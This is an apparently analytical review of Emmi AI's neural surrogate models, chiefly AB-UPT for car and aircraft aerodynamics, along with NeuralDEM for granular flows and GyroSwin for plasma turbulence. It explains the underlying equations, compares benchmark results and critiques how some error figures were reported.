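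AB-UPT attends to the encoded shape once, at the start, instead of repeatedly as the geometry-preserving UPT does. According to Emmi AI's code documentation, the published model does this only in the first block, although the software allows more. When Alkin and colleagues compared the options on DrivAerML, a single attention step at the start gave the lowest error. Adding another at the end made almost no difference, and adding another in the middle raised the error by about 2%.

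Repeated attention may still have been useful in the earlier network. AB-UPT has less need of it because its surface anchors lie on the bodywork, so their positions already convey much of the shape. In the same set of tests, removing the shape branch altogether raised the error by only 3.5%, which supports this explanation.

### Keeping the vorticity free of divergence

Vorticity has a mathematical property that a neural network can easily violate. If the velocity of the air is u = (u₁, u₂, u₃) at the point (x₁, x₂, x₃), its vorticity is the curl of u:

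ω = ∇×u = (∂u₃/∂x₂ − ∂u₂/∂x₃, ∂u₁/∂x₃ − ∂u₃/∂x₁, ∂u₂/∂x₁ − ∂u₁/∂x₂).

The divergence of the vorticity ω is ∂ω₁/∂x₁ + ∂ω₂/∂x₂ + ∂ω₃/∂x₃. Writing this in terms of the velocity u gives six second derivatives that cancel in pairs. For example, the first term contributes ∂²u₃/∂x₁∂x₂, and the second contributes the same derivative with a minus sign. The divergence is therefore zero for any smooth flow, so a line of spinning air cannot begin or end in mid-air.

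A network that predicts the three components of the vorticity ω directly has no constraint linking them, so the terms in the divergence need not cancel. On DrivAerML, the predictions of an AB-UPT model of this kind had an average divergence of 587 per metre per second, when it should be zero. A common remedy, which physics-informed neural networks use, is to penalise violations during training. This makes them smaller but doesn't rule them out.

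Alkin and colleagues instead had the network predict the velocity û and the software compute the vorticity from it as ω̂ = ∇×û, so the network doesn't output vorticity directly. The divergence of a curl is always zero, so the computed vorticity is divergence-free even when the predicted velocity is wrong.

To compute a curl, the software needs to know how the predicted velocity changes when the position shifts slightly. Anchor attention makes this possible. The prediction at a point depends only on its position and on the anchors, so the software can hold the anchors fixed and move the point. In an ordinary transformer, moving one point would change the predictions at all the others. The derivative in direction j is approximately

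∂ûᵢ/∂xⱼ ≈ [ûᵢ(x + δeⱼ) − ûᵢ(x − δeⱼ)] / 2δ,

where δ is a small distance and eⱼ a step of length one in that direction. With two shifts in each of three directions, the model has to make six extra predictions for every point. The team first trained a model without vorticity, then fine-tuned it on all the quantities.

The guarantee is exact if the derivative is exact. With the approximation above, the divergence is zero (apart from rounding) when measured with the same finite steps, and very small otherwise. The difference hardly matters for engineering.

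The guarantee of zero divergence covers only the vorticity, so the velocity AB-UPT predicts can still violate the condition ∇·u = 0 in the Navier–Stokes equations. Nor does zero divergence make the vorticity correct, since a prediction of no spin anywhere would also satisfy it. On DrivAerML the constrained model had a vorticity error of 31%, compared with 33% for direct prediction, and on the simplified bodies of AhmedML it was slightly worse than direct prediction. The constraint therefore had little effect on accuracy. It does keep false sources of spin out of the field, which matters to an engineer who traces vortices through the wake of a car. The surrogate of SUVs and aircraft didn't predict vorticity, so the constraint played no part in it.

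### Guarantees and test results

Many of AB-UPT's properties follow from its design and don't need to be established by experiment. Even with random weights, the model would process 140 million cells with computation proportional to the number of cells, return a value at any position and produce divergence-free vorticity, though its predictions would be meaningless. Only tests can show whether the trained model is accurate and whether a small sample of points is enough.

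Alkin and colleagues varied the number of anchors used in training on DrivAerML. Doubling it from about 4,000 to 8,000 reduced the error by 8%, but doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced the error by only 2%. At 131,000, the error on the test cars rose while the error on the training cars kept falling, a sign that the network had begun to memorise the training cars. About 65,000 anchors were therefore enough, or fewer than one for every 2,000 cells of the solver's mesh.

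The solver needs all those cells partly to keep its step-by-step calculation stable, but a network that predicts average flow directly from shape has no such calculation. The result still applies only to this set of 400 training cars, all variants of one saloon. A more varied set, or flows with more fine structure, might benefit from a larger sample. The paper acknowledges that full attention among the anchors would then require much more computation, because the amount grows with the square of their number.

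The researchers also tested whether anchor attention does much more than interpolate between the thousands of anchors spread over the car. On AhmedML, they estimated values at other points by simply averaging those at the three nearest anchors. The mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of anchor attention for surface pressure, 10 times for velocity and 14 times for vorticity. Anchor attention evidently does more than average nearby values, and its advantage is greatest where the flow changes most abruptly.

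Because the anchors are sampled at random, the model's predictions for the same car vary slightly from run to run. Alkin and colleagues averaged their results over ten rounds of evaluation to even this out, and also over several training runs. If an engineer runs the model once on each of two similar designs, part of the difference between the predictions comes from the random choice of anchors. Repeating the predictions with new anchors would show how large that part is, and each run takes only a few seconds.

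The most useful test for a carmaker is the one without a simulation mesh. In the main experiments, the anchors came from the solver's mesh, which engineers had made finest where they expected complicated flow, so the network benefited indirectly from their knowledge. To remove that help, the team trained a version with points spread evenly over the CAD model's surface and through the air. They used the solver's mesh points only to check the predictions during training.

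On DrivAerML, running the model without a mesh raised the error from 3.8% to 4.1% for surface pressure, from 5.9% to 6.6% for velocity, and from 35% to 77% for vorticity. The paper calls the loss of accuracy "fairly small", which is true of pressure and velocity but not of vorticity. An engineer who needs only drag could probably accept the loss and skip the meshing, since drag depends on what happens at the surface. The version without a mesh is not accurate enough for studying the vortices behind the car.

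## Tests on cars and aircraft

Emmi's researchers measured the accuracy of their aerodynamics models on held-out cases from public sets of solver runs. Most of the evidence comes from four sets:

| Data set | Shape | Simulations used | Cells in the surrounding air | Turbulence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmedML | Simplified car body | 500 | 21 million | Hybrid |
| DrivAerML | Saloon car | 484 | 142 million | Hybrid |
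| SHIFT-SUV | SUV, as estate and fastback | 1,996 | 45 million | Hybrid |
| SHIFT-Wing | Airliner wing and fuselage | 1,698 | 6 million | RANS |

### Cheaper and costlier turbulence methods

Airflow becomes turbulent when the effect of its momentum is much larger than that of its viscosity, that is, when the term u·∇u in the Navier–Stokes equations is much larger than μ∇²u. No solver can compute every eddy around a full-size car, so engineers choose which eddies to compute and approximate the rest.

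Of the methods in common use, Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) takes the least computation. It splits the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation, u = ū + u′, and solves only for the average. The averaged equations still contain the average of u′ multiplied by itself, which is not zero even though the average of u′ is. RANS replaces that term with an approximate formula, which tends to fail where the air separates from the body.

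Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes eddies down to a chosen size and approximates the smaller ones. Computing the small eddies near a surface takes too much processing power, so hybrid RANS-LES uses RANS there and LES further out. Alkin and colleagues call the hybrid method the most accurate that carmakers routinely use. They estimate that the DrivAerML simulations cost about $1 million, or roughly $2,000 per car, at the public price of rented processors. AhmedML cost about $200,000.

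A low error on the RANS wings shows only that a network can reproduce RANS results, which are smoother and probably easier to predict than the hybrid results for cars.

### Drag and lift as surface integrals

The sum of pressure and friction over a vehicle's surface, which gives the total force F, is the integral

F = ∮ [−(p − p∞) n + τ] dS,

where p is the pressure at a point on the surface, p∞ the pressure of the undisturbed air, n a vector of length one pointing out of the body, and τ the friction per unit of area. Drag is the part of F along the oncoming flow, and lift is the part at right angles to it, upwards. For a DrivAerML car, the software approximates the integral by adding up 8.8 million surface cells.

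Random errors in a surrogate's pressure predictions mostly cancel out in this sum, and an error that is equal everywhere cancels exactly, because the integral of n over a closed surface is zero. An error confined to one area does not cancel. Suppose a surrogate overestimates the pressure on 2 square metres of a car's tailgate by 5 pascals (Pa). The extra pressure adds a forward force of 10 newtons, so the predicted drag is 10 newtons too low. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.3 and a frontal area of 2.5 square metres, travelling at 30 metres per second, that is an error of about 2.4%. Field errors and force errors can therefore differ a great deal, so an engineer needs to know both.

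### NeuralCFD on DrivAerML

Bleeker and colleagues published the first of these tests in February 2025, with the NeuralCFD network. They gave it 40,000 random points from the surface of each DrivAerML car and compared the predicted pressures with the solver's. Their measure was the relative L2 error,

√Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / √Σyᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the solver's value at point i and ŷᵢ the prediction. NeuralCFD's error was 5.0%, compared with 9.1% for the original UPT and 13.8% for GINO. Transolver did better, at 3.9%. A version of NeuralCFD that could predict only at its input points reached 4.3%, so part of the gap was the price of being able to predict anywhere. On ShapeNet-Car, a set of much smaller simulations with fewer than 4,000 surface points per car, NeuralCFD beat Transolver by 6.0% to 6.8%.

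The team then trained the network to predict friction as well and calculated drag and lift. They measured the agreement with the solver by the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average over the test cars. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every car scores 0. NeuralCFD scored close to 0.97 for both forces. That sounds nearly perfect, but it leaves a typical error of √0.03, or 17%, of the spread among the cars. If the drag coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, the typical error would be about 0.0035, more than twice the uncertainty that Ashton and colleagues accepted in the solver's own averages. A model this accurate can separate good designs from bad ones but will often rank two similar designs wrongly.

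Bleeker and colleagues pre-trained a network on 4,000 cheaper RANS simulations from another dataset, DrivAerNet. This halved the number of costly simulations the network needed. The team shifted and resized the cars at random so that the network wouldn't depend on their exact position or size. At $2,000 per costly simulation, simulating 200 fewer cars would save about $400,000, minus the cost of the RANS runs.

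Fine-tuning on all the DrivAerML training data cut the mean squared error in pressure by 40% compared with training from scratch, so the typical error fell by about 23%. That is still a large gain, and Bleeker and colleagues concluded that DrivAerML is too small to train a good surrogate by itself.

### AB-UPT against eight other designs

For the AB-UPT paper, Alkin and colleagues trained AB-UPT and eight other networks on 400 cars from DrivAerML and tested them on 50. They used another 34 for checks during development, since the set has no results for 16 of its 500 cars. The split was random. All the networks had to predict the surface and the surrounding air together from about 16,000 points in each. These are some of the relative L2 errors:

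| Model | AhmedML, surface pressure | DrivAerML, surface pressure | DrivAerML, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 8.5% | 23.3% | 28.1% |
| Graph U-Net | 6.4% | 16.1% | 18.0% |
| GINO | 7.9% | 13.0% | 40.6% |
| LNO | 12.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% |
| UPT (larger decoder) | 4.3% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| OFormer | 3.6% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Transolver | 3.5% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Plain transformer | 3.4% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
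| AB-UPT | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.9% |

AB-UPT had the lowest error in every column, but its lead over a plain transformer was small, and almost zero on ShapeNet-Car (4.81% against 4.86%). Its main advantage over a plain transformer is speed on a full mesh. It beat the older designs by much more. The models differed most on vorticity, the local spin of the air, where the error was 35% for AB-UPT, 38% for Transolver, 48% for the plain transformer and 880% for PointNet. Predicting no spin anywhere would give an error of exactly 100%.

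Developers who test their own model may not set up the competing models properly. Alkin and colleagues tuned the learning rate of most of the competing models and repeated the ShapeNet-Car experiment from the original Transolver paper. Their copy of Transolver had a surface-pressure error of 7.2%, slightly lower than the 7.5% its developers had published, which is good evidence that the comparison with Transolver was fair. Their copy of GINO had a higher pressure error than the published figure (9.3% against 8.1%) but a lower velocity error.

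The Emmi team left Transolver++, the newer version of Transolver, out of its comparison. The code was not public, and when the team rebuilt the model from its description, each new feature made it worse. The fault may lie in the rebuilt version or in the original claims. Either way, AB-UPT's lead over the strongest published rival at the time is unknown.

The set-up of a test also affects the ranking. Transolver's error on DrivAerML was 4.8% in the AB-UPT paper but 3.9% in the earlier NeuralCFD paper, where it was given more surface points and had to predict only surface pressure. That difference of 0.9 percentage points is almost as large as the gap between Transolver and AB-UPT. Because the tasks differed, the two figures don't show that Transolver is as good as AB-UPT.

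Alkin and colleagues also compared AB-UPT with DoMINO, a surrogate from the chipmaker Nvidia. They retrained AB-UPT on the data split that DoMINO's developers had used and took DoMINO's results from the developers' paper. AB-UPT's error was 3.8% for surface pressure, against 15.1% for DoMINO, and 6.3% for the pressure in the air, against 21.9%. Small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

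More data would probably have improved AB-UPT further. When Alkin and colleagues trained it on subsets of the DrivAerML training set, its error fell steadily as the number of cars grew. Larger networks fitted the training cars better, but beyond a certain size they did worse on the test cars.

### Estate and fastback SUVs

The team used SHIFT-SUV to test AB-UPT with about four times as many training cars. Luminary Cloud based the set on AeroSUV, a generic vehicle from the Stuttgart research institute FKFS, and chose the range of shapes with advice from Honda. For instance, body height varies by up to 150 mm either way, and ride height by up to 30 mm. The wheels, tyres and suspension are the same in every car. Half of the full-size cars are estates, with a long roof and a steep tailgate, and half are fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear.

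In the October 2025 report, Alkin and colleagues used the random 80/10/10 split described earlier and gave the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error in pascals:

| Model | Estates, surface pressure | Fastbacks, surface pressure | Training time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 42.85 Pa | 42.33 Pa | 35 hours |
| Transolver | 8.04 Pa | 8.00 Pa | 9.5 hours |
| Plain transformer | 7.70 Pa | 7.70 Pa | 16.5 hours |
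| AB-UPT | 7.37 Pa | 7.37 Pa | 13.5 hours |
| AB-UPT, twice as wide | 6.47 Pa | 6.50 Pa | 22.3 hours |

On the estate cars, AB-UPT's error was 4% below the plain transformer's and 8% below Transolver's. The wider AB-UPT did even better, which fits the DrivAerML results, since a larger network needs more cars to train on. The team didn't train wider versions of the rivals, so only the narrow AB-UPT can be compared fairly with them. The wide model's figure comes from one training run, whereas the others are medians of five.

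The DoMINO result looks like a failed run. Its error for the pressure in the air around the estates was 682 Pa, against 2.72 Pa for AB-UPT. At this speed, the air's dynamic pressure (the rise in pressure where the flow comes to a stop) is only about 551 Pa, and most of the air around a car stays much closer to normal pressure. A model that predicted ordinary atmospheric pressure everywhere would have had a much smaller error than DoMINO. The team used Nvidia's official code and settings, but the settings evidently didn't suit these data, so the 42.85 Pa figure is weak evidence of what DoMINO can do.

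Training the network on both estates and fastbacks reduced its error on each. With the same number of training updates, the error on estates was 8.60 Pa after training on estates alone and 7.73 Pa after training on both. Accuracy on fastbacks improved almost as much. Learning about the air around one body type evidently helped the network with the other, at least when both were in the training data.

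Luminary Cloud also simulated 1,996 quarter-size cars, matching the scale of the models that FKFS tests in its wind tunnel, which let it check the solver against measurements. Training worked on either scale alone but was unstable on both together, even though Alkin and colleagues told the network each car's scale. They suspect that the two kinds of simulation pushed the network's weights in conflicting directions. Large engineering models trained on simulations from many sources could have the same problem.

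AB-UPT's lift predictions were also clearly worse for a few of the estate cars in the test set. Most of the estates have a lift below −200 newtons, meaning that the air presses them onto the road, but these few had much higher values, up to about 100 newtons. The random split had left few such cars in the training set, and the report suggests adding more. Engineers have particular reason to care about these cars, because a car that lifts at speed grips the road less well.

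Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025), the company's summary of the results, omits this problem. It gives a mean error below 1% for drag and describes the correlation for lift as "near-perfect". An average or a correlation over some 200 cars can look excellent even if the predictions for a few estates are badly wrong. The summary also claims the top result on DrivAerNet++, a dataset that neither the AB-UPT paper nor the October report uses.

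### A pressure error of 0.0064%

The October report gives the surface-pressure error of the wide SUV model as 0.0064%, while AB-UPT's error on DrivAerML was 3.8%. Nearly all of this roughly 600-fold difference comes from the quantity Alkin and colleagues divided the error by, rather than from greater accuracy.

They added up the absolute errors and divided by the sum of the pressures themselves. The SHIFT-SUV data contain absolute pressures, and atmospheric pressure at sea level is about 101,325 Pa, so

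6.47 / 101,325 ≈ 0.0064%.

Atmospheric pressure acts on every side of a car and adds nothing to drag or lift. The forces come from differences in pressure, and the natural yardstick for those is the dynamic pressure. At 30 metres per second in air of ordinary density,

½ρv² = ½ × 1.225 × 30² ≈ 551 Pa,

and 6.47 / 551 ≈ 1.2%.

An error of 1.2% of the dynamic pressure is a good result, but it is nearly 200 times the published percentage. Even a useless model can have a small error by the report's measure. If the pressure on the bodywork differs from atmospheric by 150 Pa on average, a model that predicts atmospheric pressure everywhere has an error of only 0.15%, although it would predict that pressure causes no drag.

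The DrivAerML percentages don't have this flaw. Transolver's mean squared error in the NeuralCFD paper corresponds to a typical error of 13.8 Pa, or 3.9% of the typical pressure. The typical pressure was therefore about 356 Pa, so these data must record pressure relative to the surrounding air. The SUV results for friction and velocity are also sound, because those quantities don't include a large constant. The wide model's error was about 5% for friction and 2.2% for velocity.

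The report also gives an L2 error of 0.0142% for the SUV pressures, or about 14 Pa. This measure squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, so its ratio to the mean absolute error shows how unevenly the errors are spread. The ratio would be 1.25 if the errors followed a bell curve. It is 2.2, so the model must be very accurate over most of the bodywork and much less accurate in a few places.

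### Wings near the speed of sound

Luminary Cloud built SHIFT-Wing from NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner that researchers have tested extensively in wind tunnels. The company kept only the wing and fuselage, and varied seven dimensions such as the wing's sweep and twist. It also varied the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, from 0 to 4 degrees. SHIFT-Wing contains 1,138 simulations at Mach 0.5 (half the speed of sound) and 560 at Mach 0.85, a typical cruising speed. At Mach 0.85, the air speeds up past the speed of sound over the wing and then slows abruptly at a shock, where the pressure rises sharply over a very short distance.

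An angle of attack α changes which part of the force counts as drag. With x along the fuselage and z upwards,

drag = F_x cos α + F_z sin α,  lift = F_z cos α − F_x sin α.

At an angle of attack of 4 degrees, about 7% of the vertical force counts towards drag (sin 4° ≈ 0.07). An airliner's lift is many times its drag, so a small error in the predicted vertical force can noticeably affect the drag estimate. Alkin and colleagues therefore fed the angle of attack into every block of the network.

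AB-UPT reproduced the solver's drag and lift at both speeds with an R² that rounds to 1.00, and its worst error on any test aircraft was 2%. The surface-pressure error was 5.24 Pa at Mach 0.5 and 17.7 Pa at Mach 0.85. The published percentages are again relative to absolute pressure, and they imply surrounding air at about 23,000 Pa, as at cruising altitude. The dynamic pressure is then about 4,000 Pa at Mach 0.5 and 11,600 Pa at Mach 0.85, so the errors are roughly 0.13% and 0.15% of it. By this measure, the wing model was about eight times as accurate as the SUV model, probably because the RANS data is smoother and there is no large wake like a car's.

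AB-UPT predicted friction on the wing much less accurately, with an error of 12.5% at Mach 0.5. Every model in the comparison had almost the same friction error at that speed. DoMINO's was slightly lower than AB-UPT's, even though its pressure error was nearly 40 times as large. Doubling AB-UPT's training barely changed its friction error. Since such different networks had similar errors, the limit probably lies in the data, perhaps in fine variations that the position of a point doesn't determine. The drag predictions were still good, so the friction errors must largely cancel when summed over the aircraft.

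The team trained a separate network for each speed, because one network for both did no better. They suggest that the flows are too different for what the network learns from one to help with the other. The evidence for this is thin, since mixing the speeds did little harm. The joint network's pressure errors were within 3% of those of the separate networks, with 400,000 updates across both speeds compared with 200,000 for each separate network.

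#### Clues in the solver's mesh

Luminary Cloud's solver refines its mesh as it runs, which concentrates points at the shock. The mesh therefore gives a network a more direct clue about the flow here than on DrivAerML.

When Alkin and colleagues gave the Mach 0.85 network evenly spaced points from the CAD surface instead, its force predictions became much worse. They then trained a new network on evenly spaced points, as they had for DrivAerML, and it predicted drag and lift accurately. It took 0.6 seconds for 200,000 surface points, compared with 8.4 seconds for the full surface mesh.

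#### Errors at the shock

Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, warns that in transonic flow, where some of the air moves faster than sound and some slower, an overall error figure can hide large local errors in shocks, wakes and the thin layer of air next to the surface. Emmi's own figures support this. For the pressure in the air, the relative L2 error was 2.7 times the error based on absolute values at Mach 0.5 and 5.2 times at Mach 0.85, so the errors are much more concentrated at the speed that produces shocks.

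The plots of pressure along the wing support the same conclusion. For the worst test aircraft at Mach 0.85, the report describes the predicted pressure profile as good at two of the three positions it examined along the wing. A misplaced shock may barely change the total lift but still mislead an engineer about where the load falls on the structure.

#### A larger set of wings

The 560 simulations at Mach 0.85 are few for a problem this hard. *Going with the Speed of Sound* introduced a much larger dataset of transonic simulations, covering about 30,000 three-dimensional wings, each with its own shape and flow conditions. Most earlier aerospace datasets contain only two-dimensional cross-sections of wings, which cannot show effects such as the vortices that trail from a wingtip. Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists the paper among Emmi's publications and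 dates it 1 December 2025.

The new dataset is meant for finding the best trade-offs between lift and drag, known as the Pareto front. A wing is on the front if no other wing has more lift without also having more drag. Searching for the front is demanding for a surrogate because an optimiser picks the designs with the best predicted values, and some of those look good only because the prediction is wrong. The paper tests Transolver and AB-UPT, among others, focusing on cases outside the training data.

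### Variants of one car and new kinds of car

The SUV experiment tested interpolation, because nearly every test car lies within the range of the training cars. If Luminary Cloud had drawn each car's ten measurements independently and at random, the chance that a test car's hood was higher or lower than those of all the roughly 1,600 training cars would be about 2 in 1,600. The chance that at least one of the ten measurements fell outside the training range would be about 1.2%, which amounts to two or three of the 200 test cars.

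Interpolation is useful to a carmaker that has settled on a basic shape and wants to adjust the roof, windshield and overhangs, a task much like the one in the test. The estate cars with unusual lift show that interpolation has limits even there, because ordinary measurements can combine to produce a rare flow.

The SUV results don't measure the network's error on a pickup or a van, which would have proportions, wheels and an underbody that were not in its training data. They also don't cover side winds or other speeds, because the air flowed head-on at 30 metres per second for all the full-size cars.

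DoMINO's developers chose a fifth of the test cars in their split for having drag outside the usual range, which made it a slightly stronger test than a random split. AB-UPT's surface-pressure error was 3.8% on both, so a moderate step beyond the training range did not visibly raise the average error. However, all the cars were variants of the same saloon, and the error on the cars with unusual drag could have been somewhat higher without changing the average much.

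The team trained some networks only on SHIFT-SUV's estates and others only on its fastbacks. Trying each on the other body type would have been a harder test, but the report gives no results for this. An MIT benchmark of car surrogates includes such a test, with training on fastbacks and testing on estates.

Research published since then suggests that surrogates need new simulations for a new shape. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026) tests how well five surrogates transfer from one data set to another when given a few new samples. In one comparison involving AhmedML, Transolver's error was 0.408 with one new sample and 0.136 with ten. AB-UPT was not among the five, so its errors could be higher or lower.

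Another remedy is to have a solver correct the surrogate's prediction. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, running the solver from the surrogate's prediction until the remaining error in the equations was small enough. On 16,399 transonic cases, this reduced the median squared error by a factor of more than a million compared with the surrogate alone. The solver also finished 5.8 times faster than when it started from a uniform flow. That is a far smaller speed-up than Emmi's models offer, but the answer no longer depends on whether the new shape resembles the training data.

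## Tests on particles, plasma, heat and stress

Emmi advertised its models for many uses beyond aerodynamics. In April 2025, Tech.eu listed thermal analysis and material stress testing among the tasks the company was working on. On the day of the sale, Brandstetter (2026) wrote in *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering* that Emmi's approaches "generalize across engineering verticals with minimal structural intervention", where a vertical is a single industry or field of use. The published tests outside aerodynamics mostly concern grains, powders and plasma, with much less on heat and stress.

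### The discrete element method

Sand, ore pellets and pharmaceutical powders consist of separate pieces that collide and rub against one another. The discrete element method (DEM) simulates such materials by tracking every grain. At each time step, the solver adds up the forces on a grain and applies Newton's second law,

m dv/dt = F_gravity + F_contact + F_fluid,

where m is the grain's mass and v its velocity. The last term is the push of any surrounding air or liquid. Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralDEM*, treat the contact between two grains as a damped spring. If the grains overlap by a tiny distance δ and are separating at speed w, the force between them is

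F_normal = kδ − γw,

where k is the stiffness of the spring and γ the damping. Friction acts sideways and cannot exceed μ × F_normal, where μ is the coefficient of friction.

The method is slow because collisions between hard grains are so brief that the solver needs time steps of a few microseconds. Simulating 40 seconds at 10 microseconds per step takes 4 million steps. Current studies track between a few hundred thousand and a few million grains, but an industrial furnace or reactor contains several orders of magnitude more.

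The values of k, γ and μ are also hard to measure for real, irregular grains. Engineers adjust them until the simulation reproduces a laboratory test, and must do so again if the material changes, for example by absorbing moisture.

### NeuralDEM: fields in place of grains

Earlier neural surrogates for granular materials mostly represented each grain separately and handled at most 20,000 grains. NeuralDEM instead predicts fields, which are quantities with a value at every position. This suits engineers, who usually want to know how fast a container empties or how well two powders mix rather than where a particular grain ends up.

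However, a smooth field loses some information because it averages out the different directions in which neighbouring grains jostle. Moving individual grains according to the field would soon push them into one another, so Alkin and colleagues had the network predict the large-scale results directly, as additional fields.

The design extends UPT with several branches. The main branches represent the basic physics, such as the movement of the grains and the air, and exchange information with each other. Other branches use information from the main branches to predict quantities such as mixing, but cannot influence the main branches.

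#### Emptying a hopper

A hopper is a storage container that empties through an outlet at the bottom. Alkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 hoppers with about 250,000 grains each, varying the slope of the floor and the friction between grains. They used 800 simulations for training and 100 for testing. The network predicted which positions still held grains, where those grains had started and how long they would stay.

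On the test set, NeuralDEM's predictions of how long the hopper took to empty were off by 0.19 seconds on average, in simulations of up to 40 seconds. Its predictions of the share of material left stuck inside were off by 0.41 percentage points. NeuralDEM also reproduced funnel flow, in which grains from the upper layers drop through the middle and leave before those below them.

One simulation took the solver 3 hours on 16 processors. The fastest version of NeuralDEM took 1.4 seconds on a GPU, about 7,700 times faster. That version predicts fewer output points than there are grains, and predicting all 250,000 grains takes 8 seconds. On the same 16 processors, NeuralDEM took 41 seconds with the reduced output, about 260 times faster than the solver.

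The hopper is an easy case for a surrogate because the flow is so slow and steady that the time, the slope and two friction values determine it. The network therefore takes only these four numbers as input, not the current state of the grains. As in the car tests, its accuracy shows only that it can interpolate, here between hoppers of one type. In a harder test, the team left a 20-degree range of slopes and friction angles out of the training data and called the resulting predictions "reasonable".

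The team also tried to avoid calibration by replacing the two friction values with measures of how the bulk material resists sliding, which a laboratory device called a shear cell can provide. The error in emptying time roughly doubled, to 0.40 seconds, which would still be acceptable for many purposes. But the measurements came from a simulated shear cell, so the test doesn't show that the method works with a real powder.

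#### A fluidised bed

In a fluidised bed reactor, air blown in from below lifts the grains until they churn like a boiling liquid. The grains and the air affect each other, so the solver has to combine DEM with CFD. Alkin and colleagues simulated 500,000 grains and 160,000 cells of air at 76 air speeds, with six starting arrangements of the grains for each. They trained the model on 60 of the speeds and kept the other 16 for validation.

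This model has about 850 million weights, 17 times as many as the hopper model. It predicts the state of the reactor 0.01 seconds ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Each prediction replaces 4,000 steps of the DEM solver.

The flow is chaotic, so even two solver runs with slightly different starting arrangements soon diverge. Alkin and colleagues therefore compared long-term averages. They ran the model for 28 simulated seconds (2,800 steps), although its training sequences covered only 3 seconds. The total amount of material stayed almost constant, as it should, and the average flow and rate of mixing resembled the solver's. This is strong evidence that the model is stable but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the main text shows the match in plots without giving an error, and every simulation used the same reactor shape.

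The solver needed 6 hours on 64 processor cores to simulate 3 seconds of flow in the reactor. NeuralDEM needed 11 seconds on a GPU, a speed-up of about 2,000. The reactor model is still nearly four times slower than the process it simulates, and only the hopper model is faster than real time, although the paper has "real-time" in its title.

#### What came of NeuralDEM

*NeuralDEM* predates Emmi. Co-author Thomas Lichtenegger, a particle-flow specialist at JKU, credits colleagues from "NXAI (now Emmi AI)" on his web page about the work. Emmi released the trained models in September 2025. Their licence bars commercial use, and Emmi's *NeuralDEM* model card offers the training data on request.

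Emmi promises simulation "at production scale" in its notice of the release, which also appears on the page announcing its injection-moulding model, Emmi AI's *NeuralMould* (2026). But the paper describes its test cases as "smaller and simpler than real industrial processes" and leaves heat transfer and chemical reactions to future work.

The conference talk *Data-driven large-step simulations of transport in particulate multiphase flows* (Lichtenegger and Brandstetter, 2025) covered slow processes such as heat transfer, which conventional solvers cannot simulate for long enough. Johannes Kepler University Linz leads a project on metallurgy and process engineering that runs from 2026 to 2032. Emmi is a partner, along with the metal producers Plansee and voestalpine and the plant builder Primetals.

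### GyroSwin: plasma turbulence in five dimensions

A fusion reactor uses a magnetic field to confine plasma, a gas of charged particles, at hundreds of millions of degrees. Designers need to know the heat flux, which is how much heat turbulence carries out of the plasma towards the wall.

A solver for the air around a car needs only one velocity at each position, because the molecules collide constantly and move together on average. In a plasma this hot, collisions are rare, and particles at the same position have very different velocities. The solver has to record how many particles have each velocity at each position, which takes three numbers for position and three for velocity. Charged particles also circle rapidly around the magnetic field lines. Gyrokinetic simulation averages over where they are on the circle, which reduces the six numbers to five.

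The resulting grids are huge. Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *GyroSwin*, used one with

32 × 8 × 16 × 85 × 32 ≈ 11.1 million points.

It covers only 43,520 positions, with 256 combinations of velocity at each. The quantity f, the density of particles at each grid point, follows an equation of the form

∂f/∂t + (linear terms) + v·∇f = S,

where v is the drift caused by the electric field and S stands for sources and collisions. The particles themselves produce the electric field, so v depends on f. This makes v·∇f the most computationally demanding term.

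Fusion researchers often use quasilinear models, which leave this term out. These models calculate how fast each wave in the plasma would grow on its own, then estimate the heat flux with a formula fitted to full simulations. They miss zonal flows, bands of flow that break up eddies and limit the turbulence.

GyroSwin predicts all five dimensions. It is based on the Swin transformer rather than UPT. The Swin transformer, a design from image processing, computes attention only within small windows of neighbouring tokens, and these windows shift from one layer to the next so that information gradually spreads across the grid. The network condenses the 11.1 million points into 4,352 tokens and predicts the next snapshot of the plasma. Separate parts of the network add up the particles over all velocities to predict the electric potential and the heat flux. The team also supplied the zonal flow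 as a separate input to help the network learn it.

Emmi had a small part in GyroSwin, so the model is better evidence of what Brandstetter's university group could do than of what Emmi sold. The researchers worked at JKU and the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, and Emmi appears only as Brandstetter's second affiliation. Fusion Futures, a British government programme, funded the research. The group had published a simpler version, *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence*, in February 2025.

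#### Accuracy on heat flux

Paischer and colleagues ran 255 simulations with different temperature gradients, density gradients and magnetic fields. They tested on six simulations within the range of the training settings and five outside it. These are the root mean squared errors in heat flux, where predicting no heat flux at all would give about 120:

| Method | 48 training runs, within range | 48 training runs, outside | 241 training runs, within range | 241 training runs, outside |
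|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear model | 89 | 95 | 57 | 56 |
| Gaussian process regression | 44 | 59 | 37 | 26 |
| Simple neural network | 51 | 63 | 50 | 35 |
| GyroSwin, small | 47 | 59 | 16 | 17 |
| GyroSwin, large | – | – | 18 | 26 |

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for fitting a smooth curve. Here, it and the simple neural network predict the heat flux from just four plasma settings, without simulating turbulence.

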